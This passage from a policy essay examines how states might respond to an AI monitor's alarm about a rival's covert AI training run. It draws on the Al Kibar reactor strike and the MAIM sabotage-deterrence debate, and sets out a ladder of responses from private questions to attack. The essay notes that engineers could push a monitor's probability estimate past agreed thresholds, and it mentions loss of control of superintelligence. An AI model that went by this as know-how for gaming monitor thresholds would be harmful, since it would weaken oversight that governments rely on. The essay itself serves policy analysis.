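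After the mistakes over Iraq, the agencies tested their conclusion that the building was a reactor unusually hard. Zenko's *Red Teaming Nuclear Intelligence* describes how they gave the evidence to two "red teams" that had not worked on the case. One was a private analyst who was asked to argue that the building was a reactor. Without knowing where it was, he identified it within days as a North Korean design. The other was a group of CIA analysts who were told to prove that it was something else. They considered a chemical weapons plant, a rocket facility and a vanity project of President Assad's, but the best alternative they could find was a fake reactor.

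CIA director Michael Hayden told Bush he had high confidence that the building was a reactor but low confidence that it was part of a weapons programme. His agency had found no plant for separating plutonium from used fuel and no work on a warhead. Bush told Olmert he could not justify an attack "unless my intelligence agencies stand up and say it's a weapons program". He planned to take the evidence to the UN and the IAEA and press Syria to dismantle the reactor. Olmert replied that this strategy was "very disturbing" and that Israel regarded the Syrian programme as an "existential" problem, according to Seed Daily's account of Bush's memoir. Israeli aircraft destroyed the reactor on 6 September, before Syria had loaded any fuel.

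The two leaders drew different conclusions from the failure to find any weapons work. Olmert suggested that a weapons team might be hidden inside Syria's secretive scientific research centre, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Book excerpt*. In Arms Control Wonk's *Revisiting Bush's Decision on Al Kibar* (2011), the arms-control scholar Jeffrey Lewis similarly could not see why anyone was reassured that no other facilities had been found, since the agencies might not have known where they were. His objection is strong, because the reactor was hard to explain as a civilian project. It had no power lines, was poorly suited to research and could make plutonium.

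But the leaders could have agreed on the probability of a weapons programme and still disagreed about bombing. Zenko writes that Bush worried mainly that ordering another pre-emptive attack on a Muslim country could harm American interests. Israel had more to fear from a Syrian bomb, so a lower probability would have been enough for it to justify a strike.

Hayden may also have based his confidence levels on more than the evidence. Lewis quotes the journalist Bob Woodward's report that Hayden shaped his presentation to discourage a strike because he considered the intelligence weak. In Ynet's *Ex-CIA director*, Hayden recalls telling Bush that the reactor was "part of a weapons program", which is hard to reconcile with low confidence. If a president says in advance that an attack requires a certain level of confidence, the official who assigns the confidence level can largely decide whether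 the attack happens. An agency running an AI monitor would have the same power if it could adjust the monitor's settings.

The US government said nothing publicly about the reactor for more than seven months after the raid. An official at the 2008 briefing explained that publicity would have put Syria under great pressure to retaliate. Syria denied that the site was nuclear and demolished what remained. Similarly, if A confronted B privately, B might be able to stop a project without public humiliation, but other governments could not examine the evidence.

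An AI monitor could easily put a president in Bush's position, with high confidence that B has hidden chips but low confidence about what B meant to do with them. The choice would probably be harder than Bush's, because B might have a nuclear arsenal and copies of its model in other places. Syria had no nuclear weapons, and Israel could destroy the reactor by destroying one building.

### From a private question to an attack

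Governments have several options between ignoring an accusation and going to war. The table lists the main ones, roughly from mildest to most severe.

| A's response | Harm if B is innocent | Can A undo it? | Effect if B is guilty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private question | Very little | Yes | B has to give an explanation, but also learns that A is suspicious |
| Evidence shared with other governments | Damage to B's reputation | No, because B may discover A's sources | B may face joint pressure |
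| Demand for an inspection | Possible loss of secrets | Partly | B may confess, refuse or hide the evidence |
| Chip and trade restrictions | Economic losses on both sides | Mostly | B finds it harder to expand, but keeps the chips it has |
| Sabotage | Damage, and possibly retaliation | No | The project probably suffers a delay |
| Military attack | Deaths, and possibly war | No | B loses the site, but copies of the model may survive |

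Severe measures can be easier to reverse than mild ones. A can lift painful trade restrictions, but once it releases a satellite image, it cannot undo what the image revealed about its cameras. Even trade restrictions can have lasting effects, because B may respond by developing its own chip suppliers.

The more a response would harm an innocent state, the higher the probability of guilt needed to justify it, so A would ideally start with the least harmful responses, at the top of the table, and gather evidence as it moved down. This works if a forbidden training run will take many months, but it works poorly if the run will finish in days, because trade restrictions would not affect chips that are already running. Only sabotage or an attack would be fast enough to stop the run, and A would have to decide whether to use these responses, which require the most certainty, when it had the least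 evidence.

Sabotage can be secret and need not kill anyone, which may make it attractive as a compromise, but A has to know a great deal about a project to sabotage it. The CIA prepared plans to sabotage the reactor at Al Kibar, but its deputy director told the White House that the plans would probably fail.

### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that the threat of sabotage could restrain states from racing to superintelligence. It calls this idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit; Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google; and Wang now leads Meta's AI work.

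Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a state with sole control of superintelligence could dominate all the others, or could lose control of it and endanger everyone. They therefore expect rivals to try to disable such a project before it succeeds, first with covert sabotage, then with open cyberattacks, and finally with strikes on data centres or power plants. If every state expects this, none has much to gain from trying. To make the threat more stable, Hendrycks and colleagues want states to explain which steps they would take and in what order, build data centres away from cities, and allow inspections so that nobody attacks an ordinary AI service by mistake.

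Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation for an attack, and the attack would usually be obvious. MAIM threatens to stop a project before it is finished, so each state has to know how far its rivals have got. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), an essay by Jason Ross Arnold, argues that states often won't know. American analysts might see China stockpiling chips and order sabotage when China was only preparing a national cloud computing service. They might also miss a better algorithm that needed few chips. In January 2025, DeepSeek's R1 model surprised many American officials and AI developers. Arnold also fears that each side would strike early because it expected the other to.

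Deterrence depends on how much starting a covert project raises a state's risk of sabotage. Suppose A sabotages B whenever an AI monitor raises an alarm. With the invented error rates used earlier, a 90 per cent detection rate and a 5 per cent false alarm rate, starting a project raises B's risk by 85 percentage points, which is a strong reason not to start one. If B can hide its project well enough to cut the detection rate to 30 per cent, starting one adds only 25 points, and a state that expects to gain world power might accept that risk.

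Even the better monitor would often lead A to attack innocent states, because at the earlier base rate of 2 per cent, most of its alarms would be false. If the threat deterred states and the base rate fell to 0.5 per cent, only about 8 per cent of alarms would be correct. Each new alarm would then be less believable, so A would need more independent evidence before carrying out its threat.

MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) adds that the proposal is partly circular. Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to persuade rivals to accept inspections. But A can't threaten to punish a particular step towards superintelligence that it can't see without those inspections. The clearest limit Hendrycks has proposed is an "intelligence recursion", in which thousands of AIs carry out AI research without human help. MIRI considers this too late and too hard to see from outside, since companies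 automate their research gradually.

MIRI also doubts that sabotage would do more than delay a project. Developers can return to a saved copy of their model, and even the Stuxnet computer worm probably affected only 11 per cent of the Iranian centrifuges it could have reached. In tabletop exercises MIRI describes, the United States and China commonly sabotaged each other's AI projects in secret, and both projects continued more slowly. MIRI suggests setting the limit much earlier, at making advanced chips or gathering them in large data centres. An AI monitor could detect breaches of such limits more easily, but governments would have to give up some of the benefits of advanced AI.

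Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility is a danger in any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. They expect a recursion to take months or years, which would leave time to respond, and argue that a threat can work without a precise limit. The United States has not said exactly which cyberattacks would bring a nuclear response, yet nobody has taken down its power grid. MAIM did not create the problem of poor visibility, but a policy of sabotage makes it more dangerous, because a mistaken estimate can lead directly to an attack.

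Deterrence may also become less stable as AI companies improve their security. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) accepts that mutual threats could slow both sides, but warns that if projects became very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes would remain. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, still want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient, so that rivals would be less tempted to attack it. Hendrycks and Khoja advise against strengthening defences so drastically that a rival sees it as an escalation. Resilience suits a government that is unsure about an alarm, because it is useful whether or not the accusation is true. But if B also made its projects more resilient, A would find it harder to stop a real one.

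### Agreeing on a response in advance

Before any accusation, A and B could decide how much evidence each response would require. The monitor's alarm alone might oblige B to answer a private question within 48 hours. An alarm supported by an independent record, such as a factory's sales data, might trigger an inspection. If B refused entry, or inspectors found undeclared chips, restrictions on new chips could begin automatically. Before considering anything harsher, each government could have a separate team look for an innocent explanation, as the CIA did over Al Kibar.

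With such rules, officials would not have to invent a procedure while frightened, and B could tell a routine inquiry from preparations for an attack. A's leaders could answer demands for immediate action by pointing to the next step in the agreement. Participants in the Robot Insurgency runs likewise wanted prepared plans and a private channel to China because they thought setting up cooperation during a crisis would take too long.

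The main objection is that leaders would ignore the rules when the stakes were high. RAND political scientist Karl Mueller observes in a chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues that leaders dislike rigid commitments to retaliate because they want room for manoeuvre. He says American and Russian leaders have failed to carry out such threats many times in the past decade. A precise limit can also show a rival how far it can safely go. An agreement between A and B would also not bind a third state, just as Bush's standard of proof did not restrain Olmert.

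This objection is much stronger for attacks than for inspections. A president will not bomb a nuclear power because the evidence meets an agreed standard, and will probably not hold back because it falls short if he believes his country's survival is at risk. But asking a question or admitting inspectors is far easier for a leader, and a joint secretariat could start both procedures without waiting for a political decision. Mueller also notes that states sometimes carry out a threat simply because it is in their interest. Advance agreement is therefore most likely to hold for the milder responses. It could still help with the severe ones if it got inspectors in sooner, because leaders would then have better evidence when they decided.

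The rules should depend on evidence that both sides can examine, not only on the monitor's probability. If an inspection began automatically at 90 per cent, engineers in A would be under pressure to push the monitor's estimate above that threshold, and engineers in B to keep it below. A rule based on whether the factory's records account for the chips would be harder to manipulate.

### How a false alarm could start a race

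A false accusation could do harm even if nobody attacked B. In Two Moonshots, after the report of a Chinese AGI programme, participants often recommended more investment in American AI and looser energy regulations. They also discussed giving AI companies access to secret government data. The American company's request for support may have encouraged some of this advice. But A could take all these steps in response to a false report, and B would then see a rival rapidly expanding its AI industry.

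B's leaders would know they had no covert project, so they might conclude that A had invented the accusation as an excuse to race. They could then start a project of their own in self-defence. If A's monitor detected it, A would believe the original accusation had been right.

In the late 1950s many American politicians and officials feared that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. By September 1961 satellite photographs had helped to show that it had very few. The Kennedy administration had already expanded America's missile programmes, and it kept building after the fear proved false. Data centres built in response to an accusation of covert AGI development would be just as hard to give up, since their owners would have spent billions of dollars and found customers for them.

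Game theory helps explain why neither side might stop. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the race between the United States and China. In a one-round game, the stable outcome is for both to sabotage each other, even though both economies would grow most if they cooperated. Real governments deal with each other repeatedly, which gives them more reason to cooperate, but an accusation of secret cheating can convince them that cooperation has already ended.

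Sarah Kreps, another contributor to the RAND collection, thinks the long, uncertain period before AGI is the main danger, because states may misjudge one another's progress. She suggests that a faster and more transparent race could be safer. If she is right, an agreement to delay AGI would allow more years for false alarms. Miles Brundage argues in the same collection that speed is itself dangerous, because competition leads companies and governments to neglect safety. Kreps's proposal also depends on transparency, and states that believe they are racing for their survival have strong reasons to hide their work.

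A could reduce the risk of starting a race if its first response did not advance its own AI development. It might reserve electricity and chips for a larger programme, but promise not to use them until inspectors had reported and let B verify that they remained unused. If the accusation proved false, A could release them before B had built anything in response.
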